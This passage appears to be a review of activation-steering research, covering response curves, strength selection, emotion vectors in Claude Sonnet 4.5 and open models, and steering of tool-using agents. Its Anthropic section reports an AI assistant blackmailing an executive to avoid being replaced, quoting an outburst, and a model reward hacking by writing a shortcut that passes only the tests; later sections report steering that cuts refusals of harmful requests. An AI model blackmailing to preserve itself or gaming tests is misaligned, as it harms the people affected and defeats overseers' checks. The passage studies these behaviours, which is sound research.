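If the strength keeps rising in the simplified model, all the probability goes to the token with the highest log-odds and the loss grows without limit. Real language models behave differently because they rescale each activation to a standard size, a step called normalisation, before each layer's computations and again before the final probabilities.

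Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse the effect of a large push in such a model. The push reaches the end unchanged, while the later layers receive normalised inputs, so what they add stays bounded however large α becomes. If the push is a hundred times as long as everything else combined, the prompt accounts for about one per cent of the result after the last rescaling. As α grows, the next-token probabilities approach those that the direction d would produce alone, which are the same for every prompt, so the loss levels off.

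The remaining words are mostly related to the concept. At a strength of 200 raw differences, the likeliest tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths, "superior" and "brilliant" for sycophancy, and "absurd", "thieves" and "truth" for lying. Repeated compliments are at least related to sycophancy, but saying "thieves" is not lying. At high enough strength, steering towards a behaviour produces words associated with it instead of the behaviour itself.

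### Tests on eleven models

The experiments covered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, with GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models in between. The twelve concepts included character traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as medicine and coding. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 texts written as if the concept were speaking. The comparison texts, which lacked the concept, were usually 500 samples that the tested model generated from an empty prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues averaged the activations over each text, then steered one layer at a time with the difference between the two sets' means.

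In a talk in February 2026, Garreau showed token probabilities for strengths from 0 to 200, concept probabilities for strengths from −40 to 40, and losses for strengths from −100 to 100, with strength in units of the raw difference. These wide ranges show the whole shape of a curve, including its plateau, but less detail in the narrow range of strengths at which anyone would want to use the model.

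The researchers fixed a prompt and plotted how the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely at a strength of 200 changed with strength. Most rose, peaked and fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. But this selection leaves out every token that had faded by that strength, so the plots test the theory on a small and favourable part of the vocabulary. The theory was less accurate about which tokens dominate at large strengths. Those tokens had the most extreme log-odds when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered a middle one.

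To measure concept probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, giving 384 texts at each strength. A judge model, again Gemma 3 12B, marked whether each text contained the concept. They instructed it to count any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A high score therefore means that concept words appeared, but the output may still be unusable.

The curves were mostly S-shaped, though in the appendix the researchers claim only that the prediction held more often than it failed. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic when early layers were steered, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again, and the researchers traced these dips to two causes.

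One departure from the simplified model involved punctuation. Over some ranges of strength, the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, and the output degenerated before concept words took over. The model does not easily explain this, because it assumes that only tokens of the target concept have positive log-odds. In practice, a difference of means picks up anything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. The texts with the concept were lists of short first-person sentences, and the others were free-running samples, so the direction may well have included some punctuation as well as the concept.

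The other cause was the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of related words that should not count, removed most of that rise. The correction is reasonable, but they made it after seeing a curve that disagreed with the theory, and they showed it for only two concepts in one model. Applying the stricter prompt to every curve would be a fairer test. In a separate comparison, three instruction-tuned judges produced similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model, trained only to predict text, was unreliable as a judge.

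Agreement was clearest for the loss, which the researchers measured on a million tokens of web text. In all the models, the loss was lowest around zero strength, curved upwards on both sides and levelled off at large strengths. For the evil direction, they also tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and accuracy fell as the strength rose.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found similar curves with a different measure. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B matched pairs of answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. They measured preference for the concept as the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Their second measure, utility, was based on the sum of the two probabilities, so it fell when the model stopped giving either sensible answer. As strength rose, preference increased linearly and then flattened. Utility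 was highest near zero strength, then declined and eventually levelled off.

The simplified model predicts the straight part for any two tokens, since the log of their probability ratio changes by α times the difference in their log-odds. That line would never bend, so something the model leaves out must cause the flattening. One candidate is normalisation. Xu and colleagues propose another, that activations normally occupy a limited region and the later layers handle anything outside it badly. They support this by fitting curves derived from it to their measurements. The two explanations are compatible, because the normalisation argument describes the limit of very large strengths, while the limited region would matter more at the much lower strengths where usable text can already break down.

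### Does steering always hurt?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the loss curve that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". "Global" here refers to average loss on the training distribution, and their theorem assumes a model that already predicts that distribution perfectly. Any change to the model's predictions must therefore increase the loss, even one that makes the model more honest or polite. Web text contains plenty of rudeness, for example, so a model steered to be reliably polite will predict that text less well.

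Xu and colleagues also trained small updates to the models' weights and scaled them up and down like a steering vector. Preference and utility followed much the same curves as they did with steering. Moving a model away from its trained state seems to reduce its utility whichever way it is done.

Steering can still improve performance on a particular task. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered a one-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions and school maths problems, at six strengths from 0 to 0.5 on the method's own scale. Accuracy on both tasks rose with strength and began to fall only at 0.5, and most of the strengths tested gave higher accuracy than no steering. A small model makes many mistakes on such problems, so its error on them is not at a minimum, and the argument that moving in any direction increases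 error does not apply.

On some tasks, performance does not decline within the range of strengths tested. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering changed which software tool a model called. Eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters reached high accuracy at strengths between 0.5 and 1.0 and kept it up to 3.0, the highest strength tested. The base models stayed weak or lost accuracy at high strength. Each data point comes from only 20 pairs of tools, so small declines could have gone unnoticed. The test is also narrow, and a model may pass it at strengths that would degrade a page of prose.

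Even cross-entropy can improve if it is calculated on different text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured how well the unsteered model, given a system prompt asking for the desired trait, predicted text that the steered model wrote. For two of its methods, this loss was lowest near the best steering strength. A third method showed the same pattern for compassion but not for honesty, where the loss rose at higher strengths. These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. This loss instead measures how closely the steered model's writing matches what the unsteered model would write if instructed to show the trait, and moderate steering can improve that match.

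### A two-step rule for choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues turn their results into a procedure for choosing the strength. They first find the largest strength at which the model has not clearly broken down. Signs of breakdown include a few tokens having nearly all the probability, or the output being the same whatever the prompt. They then search between zero and that strength for the value that makes the concept most frequent without lowering quality past a set limit, such as a maximum rise in loss.

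If the concept and the loss both rise steadily, the second step is easy, because the best strength is the largest one the budget allows. In the joy example, a budget of 0.1 allows a strength of about 0.63, which raises the joy words from 0.40 to 0.60. The quadratic formula could shorten the search further, because one measurement at a weak strength gives the coefficient, from which we can estimate the limit. Here the estimate would be 0.67, which is slightly too high, so it would still need a check.

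When punctuation or something else makes the concept curve dip, the largest permitted strength may not be the best one, so developers have to test the whole range. Steered agents (covered in a later section) can produce even less regular curves. The rule also doesn't specify how large the budget should be or how to measure quality. A small rise in loss on web text gives little information about whether a model can still do arithmetic or follow a long set of instructions, so a developer would do better to base the budget on performance at the model's intended task.

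The remaining search can be large. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers using three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model sorted the answers into three groups: those without the concept, those that had it and still addressed the prompt (successes), and those that no longer addressed the prompt coherently. As strength rose, the first group shrank and the third grew, so the share of successes rose and then fell. This peak is consistent with the S-shaped curve because the lenient judge in the earlier experiments counted concept words in broken text as successes.

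Steering succeeded 11 to 23 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model and the method, but the strengths tested included many that were bound to be too weak or too strong. The useful range of strengths differed greatly between concepts. For some, the output went from unaffected to incoherent within an interval so small that a coarse search could miss it, while others had a wide usable range. Prompts made a smaller difference. Formatting concepts, such as using emojis, succeeded less often than concepts such as giving a warning or adopting a persona.

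The strength needed also differed between setups. In two of the models, directions from a trained classifier needed about 20 times the strength that differences of means did. In the third model, the classifier directions needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two.

Fan and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by predicting its results. They trained a classifier that compares the model's activations with and without steering over the first few generated tokens and predicts whether the full answer will be steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. On concepts it had not seen in training, it scored around 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Choosing strengths from these predictions gave nearly the best achievable results while generating only a small fraction of the text a full search would need.

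## Steering emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of the response curves so far show how often words or concepts appear in a model's text. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues from Anthropic's interpretability team reported steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions such as calm and desperation. They looked at the model's choices and actions as well as its text, measuring which activities it preferred and how often it blackmailed someone or cheated on a programming task.

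### From stories to vectors

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". Claude wrote 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, roughly 205,000 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, which gave one vector per emotion.

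Some of these vectors also responded to features of text unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore removed the main directions of variation in neutral transcripts, enough to account for half the variance. This reduced token-to-token noise in the readings, but the main findings held without this step.

The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the stated dose increased the reading for "afraid" and lowered the reading for "calm". The readings follow the emotion that matters for the current phrase or the next one, not a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's own at the end. Adding a vector is cruder because it raises the reading whether or not the emotion fits the phrase.

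The "calm" vector was computed by subtracting an average over other emotions, so it points from the average emotional story towards a calm one. Subtracting the vector therefore does not return the model to neutral. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "desperate" is among the five words whose probability the "calm" vector lowers most. Subtracting "calm" probably pushes the model somewhat towards desperation, so similar results from subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" are not independent evidence.

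Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person experiencing an emotion and are caused by the model's representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) only partly accepts the comparison with human emotions, even at the functional level. It notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's representations are consistent. It also argues that the vectors change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. These objections are about what to call the effects and don't change the steering results.

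### Shifting the model's preferences

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They compared the logits for the answers "A" and "B" and converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

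The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion concepts on the words describing the activity. Activities with a higher reading for "blissful" tended to have higher Elo scores (correlation 0.71), and those with a higher reading for "hostile" tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.74).

Next they split the activities into two groups of 32 and steered only the tokens that described activities in one group. They tried 35 emotion vectors across the middle layers, at a strength of half the average activation length. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77 per cent of comparisons when steered with "blissful" and 15 per cent when steered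 with "hostile".

These shifts are large next to the differences between similar options, but small for the whole range of scores. If the fraud activity had gained the average 212 points, its score would have been 795, still far below the score for formatting tables.

Across the 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector on preference closely followed that vector's correlation with preference in the unsteered model (r = 0.85), so measurements taken without steering predicted which vectors would raise preference and by how much. The 35 results are not independent evidence, because the vectors differ mainly in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is). Much of the correlation may come from pleasant emotions making an option more attractive.

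The experiment used only one strength, 0.5, so it does not show how the effect varies with strength. That is five times the strength at which Anthropic judged that text from Claude Opus 4.6 was still intact, although Anthropic steered Opus at every layer. The preference test would not reveal damage to the writing, because it measures only which of two letters the model chooses.

### Desperation, calm and misconduct

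In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the test on an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

The "desperate" representation first became more active while the model read desperate-sounding emails from other people. Its activity rose again as the model wrote its own response, spiked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. This pattern could be a by-product of the decision, so the researchers steered the model to test whether the representation influenced the decision.

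Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced some of the most extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so the results don't all fit a single scale from agitated to relaxed, on which less nervousness and more calm would have similar effects. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model lost a hesitation that had been holding it back. Someone who wanted a steadier model could therefore make it safer by adding the "calm" vector or more dangerous by subtracting the "nervous" one.

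The same two vectors affected reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. In one example, Claude had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its legitimate solution was too slow, but it then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The reading for the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

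Sofroniew and colleagues plotted the rate of reward hacking against steering strength on a set of such tasks. Adding "desperate" increased the rate and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" raised it by about as much as adding "desperate" did. With "calm" subtracted, the model wrote capitalised outbursts and celebrated when the tests passed. With "desperate" added, its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, though it cheated just as often. Someone judging the strength of the steering by the tone of the text would have missed its effect on behaviour.

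*Gemotions*, a self-published replication on the open model Gemma4-31B, repeated the blackmail test at one steering strength, with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 82 per cent of trials with calm added, 86 per cent without steering, 89 per cent with desperation added and 91 per cent with calm subtracted. The order matches Anthropic's results, but the evidence is weak. Even the largest gap, nine points, would arise by chance about 6 times in 100, and the 86 per cent rate without steering left little room for an increase.

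### Two possible kinds of overshoot

Anger had a different response curve, increasing blackmail at moderate strength but reducing it at high strength. With strong anger, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed the leverage that blackmail requires. The behaviour had overshot, and a more reckless act replaced blackmail, much as "ecstatic" takes probability from "happy" in the simplified model of the previous section. An evaluation that counted only blackmail would have recorded strong anger as an improvement over moderate anger, so researchers who steer an agent also need to record what it does when it doesn't show the behaviour they are counting.

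Steering with positive emotion vectors could overshoot in another way, by making a model flattering when the vectors are strong and harsh when they are suppressed. Sofroniew and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that emotion vectors influence, but Anthropic's summary of their work does not describe this trade-off.

Results from open models only partly support the idea that a less positive model flatters less. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along one axis for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and another for arousal (how calm or excited it is). They measured sycophancy as the share of multiple-choice answers that agreed with an opinion the user had stated. On political questions, steering towards negative valence lowered the share from 78 to 47 per cent, but 47 per cent is close to what a model would score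 by picking between two answers at random. On questions about language research, steering in either direction lowered agreement, from 97 per cent to 91 with negative valence and to 85 with positive valence. None of these tests measures harshness, which would require judging how the model words its criticism.

### Tone, refusals and task success in open models

Sun, Yan and colleagues derived their two axes from vectors for 27 emotions, by finding the combinations of vectors that best matched the model's own ratings of each emotion's pleasantness and intensity. They steered every layer and token position, and a separate model scored the tone of replies to 130 neutral prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The strongest steering along the valence axis raised the pleasantness score by 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by 0.73 in the other, and the score changed steadily at strengths in between.

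Arousal was harder to lower than to raise. The strongest upward push raised the arousal score by 0.50, while the strongest downward push lowered it by only 0.16. Steering valence also raised arousal in both directions, by 0.49 when the push was positive and 0.22 when it was negative. As valence steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the tone of the replies therefore changed steadily, while arousal fell and then rose.

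*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more curves with a peak or a trough. Its system, E-STEER, uses sparse autoencoder features to set valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10. It scales each steering vector to the length of the activation it is added to. In Qwen3-8B, success on logic, programming and maths problems was highest at moderate settings. An arousal setting of +3 gave the best results, on average 4.7 per cent better than neutral.

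Sun, Li and colleagues relate this to psychological research in which moderate arousal improves people's performance and too much worsens it. The shape alone is weak evidence for the parallel, because a strong push in either direction usually damages a model and would produce a similar curve. That damage doesn't explain why the peak lies away from zero. In one logic test, success rose from 57.5 per cent at neutral valence to 60.7 per cent at +3 and +6. The gain is small, and picking the best of several settings after seeing the results tends to exaggerate it. However, the researchers found a similar gain in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, where success rose from 54.5 to 57.1 per cent.

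They also checked whether any set of features would have the same effect. On the logic problems, the gap between the best and worst valence settings was 34.1 per cent of the average success rate with the emotional features, but only 3.4 per cent with randomly chosen ones. The choice of features therefore mattered, although the emotional features may have affected reasoning for some reason other than that they represent emotion.

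The two studies mostly measure different things, so their findings on whether emotion steering has steady effects can seem to conflict. When Sun, Li and colleagues measured the tone of stories that their system wrote, the measured emotion rose almost linearly with the chosen setting, with correlations of 0.98 for valence and arousal and 0.92 for dominance. With the same intervention, task success rose and then fell as the setting increased. Tone depends on word choice throughout the text, which steering shifts directly. A maths answer is right only if a whole chain of steps is right, so steering that keeps making the text more cheerful can slightly improve accuracy at first and then reduce it.

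Task results in the other study are compatible with this. With steering at an arousal strength of 0.20, Llama's accuracy on 500 maths problems fell from 39.2 per cent to 38.6 per cent in one direction and 37.8 per cent in the other. These differences are too small to show where accuracy peaks.

Although refusal is a behaviour, it changed almost steadily with steering in the valence-arousal study. Raising arousal made Llama refuse less, and lowering arousal made it refuse more. Sun, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the few words that begin refusals. In Llama, 77.1 per cent of refusals contained "I can't", and no compliant answer did. When the researchers froze the logits of 21 such marker words at their initial values, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. Between strengths of +0.30 and −0.30, the log of the ratio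 between refusal and compliance words changed almost in proportion to strength, as the formula for competing tokens predicts. A behaviour that depends on a few opening words can therefore respond as steadily as tone. Blackmail requires the model to choose among several actions, which may be why steering strongly towards anger could make it do something else instead.

The largest changes in refusal are of limited use because they came with a lot of abnormal text. A strength of +0.45 on the study's scale cut refusals of harmful requests from 87 to 5 per cent, but 29 to 71 per cent of replies under arousal steering at that strength were abnormal. Abnormal text stayed below 2 per cent up to a strength of 0.20. Within that range the refusal rate moved only a few points, to 91.5 per cent at −0.20 and 82.5 per cent at +0.10.

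Lowering arousal also made Llama refuse requests it should have answered. On one set of harmless questions, refusals rose from 20 to 86 per cent at a strength of −0.45. Sun, Li and colleagues saw something similar in E-STEER. Lower valence, lower arousal and higher dominance reduced the risk of harmful or false answers, but at a high dominance setting many replies were generic statements that the model could not answer. A calmer model may score as safer partly because it answers fewer requests.

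The effect of steering can also depend on how the vectors are computed. When Sun, Yan and colleagues steered with individual emotions, adding anger, fear, joy or sadness increased refusals of harmful requests in every case. They computed each vector by subtracting a neutral-text baseline, so the vectors may all share a component for emotional text in general. Anthropic's vectors should contain less of this component because its researchers subtracted the average across emotions. Results for "joy" or "sadness" from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

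### Steering compared with prompting

An alternative to steering with a calm vector is to tell the model to be calm. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with vector steering, using a set of tests called PsySET. Their prompts asked for an emotion and set its level with words such as "slightly" or "intensely", and they applied vectors at different strengths. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each reply, and quality scores run from 1 to 5. Vector strength is the number by which a unit vector was multiplied.

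| Method | Level or strength | Replies with the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Medium | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Instruction | High | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Instruction with examples | High | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 3.0 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 5.0 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
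| Vector at all layers | 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector at all layers | 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Changing the instruction from medium to high intensity changed the success rate by only about 3 points, whereas raising the vector's strength from 3.0 to 5.0 at two layers changed it by 24. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that vectors give finer control over intensity. A plain instruction and the vector at 5.0 both succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, but the steered replies were less fluent and less coherent. The highest success rate in the table came from text that fell below the researchers' own minimum fluency score of 4.

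The success rate is only a rough measure of intensity, since it counts how many replies show the emotion, not how strongly. It is also a poor guide to other signs of the emotion. With the vector applied at all layers at a strength of 0.80, 92.4 per cent of replies expressed the intended emotion, but the model chose that emotion only 33.8 per cent of the time when asked a multiple-choice question about its current state. It chose the intended emotion 100 per cent of the time with instructions, and 98.6 per cent of the time with the vector applied at two layers at a strength of 5.0.

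Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found a much larger advantage for prompting. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Prompting averaged 0.894, a vector trained both to detect and to produce a concept averaged 0.543, and adding a difference-of-means vector averaged 0.239. Prompting's average rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the difference-of-means average hardly changed.

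Wu and colleagues evaluated steering fairly by choosing the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half. But their score depends on a single good setting, so it does not measure whether a user can strengthen a concept slightly. Their concepts also came from labels for sparse autoencoder features, and these labels often describe particular words, so the size of the gap may not be the same for emotions.

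E-STEER compares graded control more directly. Sun, Li and colleagues requested a range of emotional levels through both prompting and steering, then measured the tone of the resulting stories. Prompting also produced graded tone, with a correlation of 0.94 between requested and measured valence, compared with 0.98 for steering. The gap was wider for dominance, at 0.78 for prompting and 0.92 for steering. The tool that measured dominance agreed with human ratings at only 0.51, so correlations this high probably describe averages over many stories, and either method may be much less precise for a single reply.

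## Steering an agent's traits

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns, calling tools such as a web search and reading the results. Steering can change whether an agent acts, which tool it picks, or whether it can still write a valid tool call. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered an agent for five traits and found response curves of three different shapes.

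### Five vectors and fifty tasks

Yap used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It has 35 billion parameters but sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so about 3 billion are active for each token. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration, which here means a willingness to try new approaches and go beyond the original task. Yap built 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait and the other meant to suppress it.

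Yap trained sparse autoencoders at nine points in the model and, for each trait, chose the one whose features differed most between the two kinds of prompt. A linear probe then learned a weight w for each feature, so that the weighted sum of the features predicted which kind of prompt the model had read. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions d, using the same weights:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

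Clamping features would have been less flexible, because these autoencoders keep only the most active features for each token, and boosting any other feature has no effect. Yap added αv at one layer without scaling v to length 1. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.6 and the deference vector 28.5, so a strength of α = 2 is a push of 21 for autonomy and 57 for deference.

The agent faced 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis, with up to five turns in each. It could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran every scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steering settings, for a total of 1,800 runs. The main measures were how many questions the agent asked the user and how many other tool calls it made (referred to below as actions). Without steering, the agent averaged 1.04 questions and 0.30 actions per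 scenario, and it called no tool in 38 per cent of scenarios.

Yap reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results. For example, the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 cut the average number of questions per scenario from 1.04 to 0.12. The standard deviations, which measure the spread, were 1.65 and 0.33. They combine to about 1.2, so d is roughly −0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. With 50 scenarios per setting, only large effects are easy to detect.

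### Three response shapes

The table shows the average number of actions per scenario, then the share of scenarios with no tool call, when Yap steered every token position.

| Strength α | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.44 (58%) | 0.72 (52%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.22 (46%) | 1.48 (58%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 0.00 (100%) | 4.00 (26%) |
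| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | not tested | not tested |

Steering with the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 increased the agent's actions sevenfold (d = 1.01, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 1.43). Actions stayed near that level at 3, but at 5 the agent made no tool calls in any scenario. Questions also fell to zero at 5, so counting them alone would not have shown that the agent had stopped making tool calls.

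The deference vector had the same kind of curve but a narrower useful range. A strength of 1 did little, 2 worked, and 3 stopped all tool calls. When Yap steered only while the model was reading the prompt, a strength of 2 worked slightly better (d = 0.80 instead of 0.76). At a strength of 3 with this method, the agent still made no tool calls in 84 per cent of scenarios.

Yap describes the tool-use curve as a phase transition, in which moderate steering makes the agent worse before strong steering produces a new, stable behaviour. The worsening appears only in the share of scenarios without a tool call, which rose from 38 to 58 per cent before falling to 26, while the average number of actions rose at every step. The initial rise amounts to ten scenarios out of 50, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 20, so the evidence for the worsening is weak.

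The new behaviour at a strength of 3 was mostly web searching, which made up 88 per cent of tool calls. This behaviour may be less stable than the average suggests. Actions rose by 3.7 per scenario, but d was only 0.39, which implies a standard deviation of more than ten actions. With an average of 4, a spread that wide means at least one run made dozens of calls within its five turns. Part of the increase may come from a few runs that kept repeating searches.

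Steering for persistence and risk calibration followed the third pattern, suppressing questions without replacing them with anything else. At its best setting, the persistence vector reduced questions, but not significantly (d = −0.45), and stronger settings only suppressed questions further. The risk vector reduced questions (d = −0.51) without adding actions (d = 0.00), and the agent made no tool call in 70 per cent of scenarios. However, in a separate comparison in the paper, both vectors slightly increased actions at a strength of 2 (d about 0.25). Neither increase was significant, but the suppression may have been less complete than Yap describes.

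### Why probe accuracy and vector length did not predict the shape

The probes for risk calibration and tool use were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792 (1 is perfect). They used the same autoencoder at the same layer, and their vectors had similar lengths, 22.5 and 23.8. Yet one vector made the agent search the web and the other mostly silenced it. The deference probe was less accurate than the risk probe, with an R² of 0.737, but its vector still made the agent act more.

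Like a difference of means, a probe can pick up anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including wording that has no influence on what the agent does later. Its weights may also cancel noise shared by several features, so the probe's direction may differ from the direction in which activations move when the trait changes. Yap concludes that the risk direction correlates with cautious or bold behaviour but does not cause it. That conclusion may be too strong, because the measures were all counts of tool calls and could have missed a change in how boldly the agent reasoned.

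Vector length was no better a guide to the effect. At a strength of 3, the deference push stopped all tool calls, while the tool-use push did not, even though it was longer. The tool-use push was 12.8 times the root mean square of the activations, and the deference push was 10.2 times. If root mean square has its usual meaning, the typical size of a single number in the activation, these pushes were about 28 and 23 per cent of an activation's length.

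### Are the five traits one axis?

The vectors for all five traits made the agent ask less. Yap therefore argues that the traits share one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently, and that the choice of tool is secondary. The autonomy vector led the agent to use a mix of code and web searches, the tool-use vector led it to use almost entirely searches, and the deference vector led it to use a broader mix of tools.

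The scoring accounts for some of this pattern. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no questions and as deferential if it contains any, so the two scores are the same measurement with opposite signs. An agent that does nothing asks no questions and so gets the maximum autonomy score. Persistence and risk calibration, the two vectors that failed to redirect the agent, had the largest effects on the autonomy score, with d = 1.29 for both.

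Yap replies that the tool-use and risk scores come from separate counts and show the same pattern. But the risk score is the share of tool calls that run code or write files, and the unsteered agent almost never did either, so almost any steering that gets it to act can raise both scores.

The deference result also fits the theory poorly. Adding the deference vector made the agent ask fewer questions, which counts as less deferential on the study's own score. This is possibly because the training prompts defined deference partly as taking instructions literally and not challenging them, and an agent that does so may proceed with the task without asking questions.

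The vectors are nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086, so no single direction explains the shared effect. Yap suggests that steering along different vectors leads to the same behaviour. A simpler explanation is that asking the user is easily disrupted, and many disturbances would reduce it. Testing random vectors of the same length would help to distinguish the two explanations. So would testing negative strengths, which should make the agent ask more if there is a real axis. Yap reports neither test, so the data support a common effect on asking but do not yet establish a common axis.

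### Potency and efficacy

Developers usually choose a steering strength in chat, but the same strength may have a different effect in an agent. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) gave models the same requests in plain chat and in ReAct, an agent format that alternates thoughts, tool calls and tool outputs. Pinto added a refusal direction at the same strength in both formats and divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. A ratio of 1 means the effect carries over unchanged.

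For steering that lowered refusal, the ratio was 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B, 1.41 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B. It was between 1.14 and 1.26 in three other models, with intervals that included 1. A strength tuned in chat could therefore be far too high or too low in an agent, depending on the model.

A ratio at one strength doesn't reveal why the effect changed. Steering may have become more potent, meaning that it takes less strength to produce a given effect, or more effective, meaning that the largest attainable effect has grown. Suppose the effect, in percentage points, follows

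effect = E × α / (α + m)

Here E is the largest attainable effect, which measures efficacy, and m is the strength that produces half of that effect, which measures potency (a lower m means higher potency). In the table, chat has E = 60 and m = 10, agent A has E = 60 and m = 5, and agent B has E = 80 and m = 10.

| Strength α | Chat | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
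| 40 | 48 | 53 | 64 |
| Largest attainable | 60 | 60 | 80 |

At a strength of 10, both agents have a ratio of 1.33. To return to the chat effect of 30 points, a developer would cut the strength to 5 for agent A or 6 for agent B, so the mistake would be small. But agent B reaches 60 points at a strength of 30, while agent A never can. An evaluator who wants to know the worst that steering could do needs E, which can't be determined from the ratio.

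In a later analysis, Pinto tested wider ranges of strength, fitted an S-shaped curve in each format, and compared the midpoints. The ratio was ambiguous in real data too, since the same ratio can go with opposite changes in potency. Among 80 comparisons between cases where the agent needed less strength and the one case where it needed more, nine had overlapping ratios.

### What changed between chat and agent

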